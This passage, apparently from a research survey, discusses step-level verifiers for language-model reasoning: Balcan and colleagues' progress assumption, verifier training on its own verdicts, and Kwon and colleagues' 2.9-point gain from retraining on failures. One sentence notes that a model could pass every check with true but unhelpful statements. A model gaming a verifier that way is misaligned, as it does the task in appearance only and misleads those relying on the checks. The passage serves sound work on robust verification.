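This kind of amplification works only if the verifier checks progress as well as logic. Otherwise, a model could pass every check by writing true statements that don't help solve the problem. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume that any accepted sequence of steps can still be extended to a full solution. To meet this assumption, the verifier must judge relevance, which a prefix-only judge has the least information to assess.

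The verifier's verdicts also affect which steps it judges next, since a model that has just had a step rejected may write something unlike anything in the training data. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained on recorded exchanges with an expert can accept many more bad steps than one trained on the situations its own verdicts create. Taking a similar approach in practice, Kwon and colleagues studied where their first verifier kept failing, added 848 examples of those failures to its training data, and raised average accuracy by 2.9 points.
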